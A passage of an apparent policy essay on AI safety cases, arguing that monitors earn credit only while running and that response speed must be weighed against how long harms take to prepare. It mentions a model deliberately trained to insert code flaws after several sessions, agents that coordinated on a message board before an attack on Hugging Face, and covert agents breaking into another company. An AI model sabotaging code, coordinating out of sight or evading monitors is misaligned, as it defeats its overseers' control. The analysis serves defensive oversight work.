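A safety case should also credit a monitor only while it is running and only for the traffic it covers. Besides the contractor platforms, Mowshowitz's summary of the August report, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Since then, Anthropic has begun building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These should help, but developers also need to check continuously that the protections are on.

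An inexpensive check would be to send a known test case through every route to the model each day and raise an alarm if the filter does not block and log it. On the contractor platforms, this check would have raised an alarm on the first day. Developers should also retest a monitor after changing it. In April, Anthropic was regularly updating its second-stage filters without measuring how many real cases the new versions missed, so its result of four out of five may soon have become outdated.

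Outsiders have not yet confirmed much of this evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a fairly light review carried out for METR and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the review but made no redactions. A reviewer who only reads a report can assess its reasoning but can't confirm that a monitor is running or that staff would answer a page at night. The reviewer would learn more by watching a few unannounced drills.

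### How much of the argument response can carry

One argument for relying heavily on fast response is that monitoring can catch misbehavior that testing before release misses. Anthropic deliberately trained a model to insert flaws into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. Anthropic's pre-release audit missed the model, but its monitoring detected the harmful behavior. Developers can also cut off access to a served model within hours, and an early warning from a minor incident may help them prevent a serious one. Anthropic considers that warning a benefit that can outweigh a small amount of harm.

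These are good reasons to invest in response, but they apply only to faults that somebody notices and takes seriously. In the exposure example, most of the problem comes from hidden faults, which quicker repairs don't address. At OpenAI, staff saw the agents' message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the tests continued. A developer whose safety case relies heavily on response should therefore show how its whole organization performs, from detection to containment, and not just how quickly it can change a setting.

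Others might give response no credit in a safety case for catastrophic harm. One failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe, and containing many small incidents is weak evidence that developers could contain a catastrophic one. Some harms also happen too fast for anyone to respond. Clymer and colleagues leave fast-acting threats as an open problem, and Anthropic's pilot report found less reassurance about harm from a single action than about harm from long, complicated plans.

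This objection is correct for fast-acting harms, where a developer should claim no credit for response unless a tested monitor can block the action before it runs. But some catastrophes require long preparation, and interrupting that preparation can prevent them. Giving no credit in those cases would treat a developer that can withdraw its model in an hour like one that has published the weights, and would remove a reason to build better monitors. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations can be so conservative that they "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

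Comparing T and L settles most of this disagreement, provided the developer does it separately for each kind of harm and uses a high estimate of T and a low estimate of L. A developer with a five-week window could claim credit for interrupting a weapons project that needs months of help through a publicly known jailbreak, but not for stopping an attacker who needs only one session. A developer with an eight-month window could not claim credit for stopping covert agents that need 46 days to break into another company, unless it had live monitors and had shown in drills that they catch this kind of behavior.
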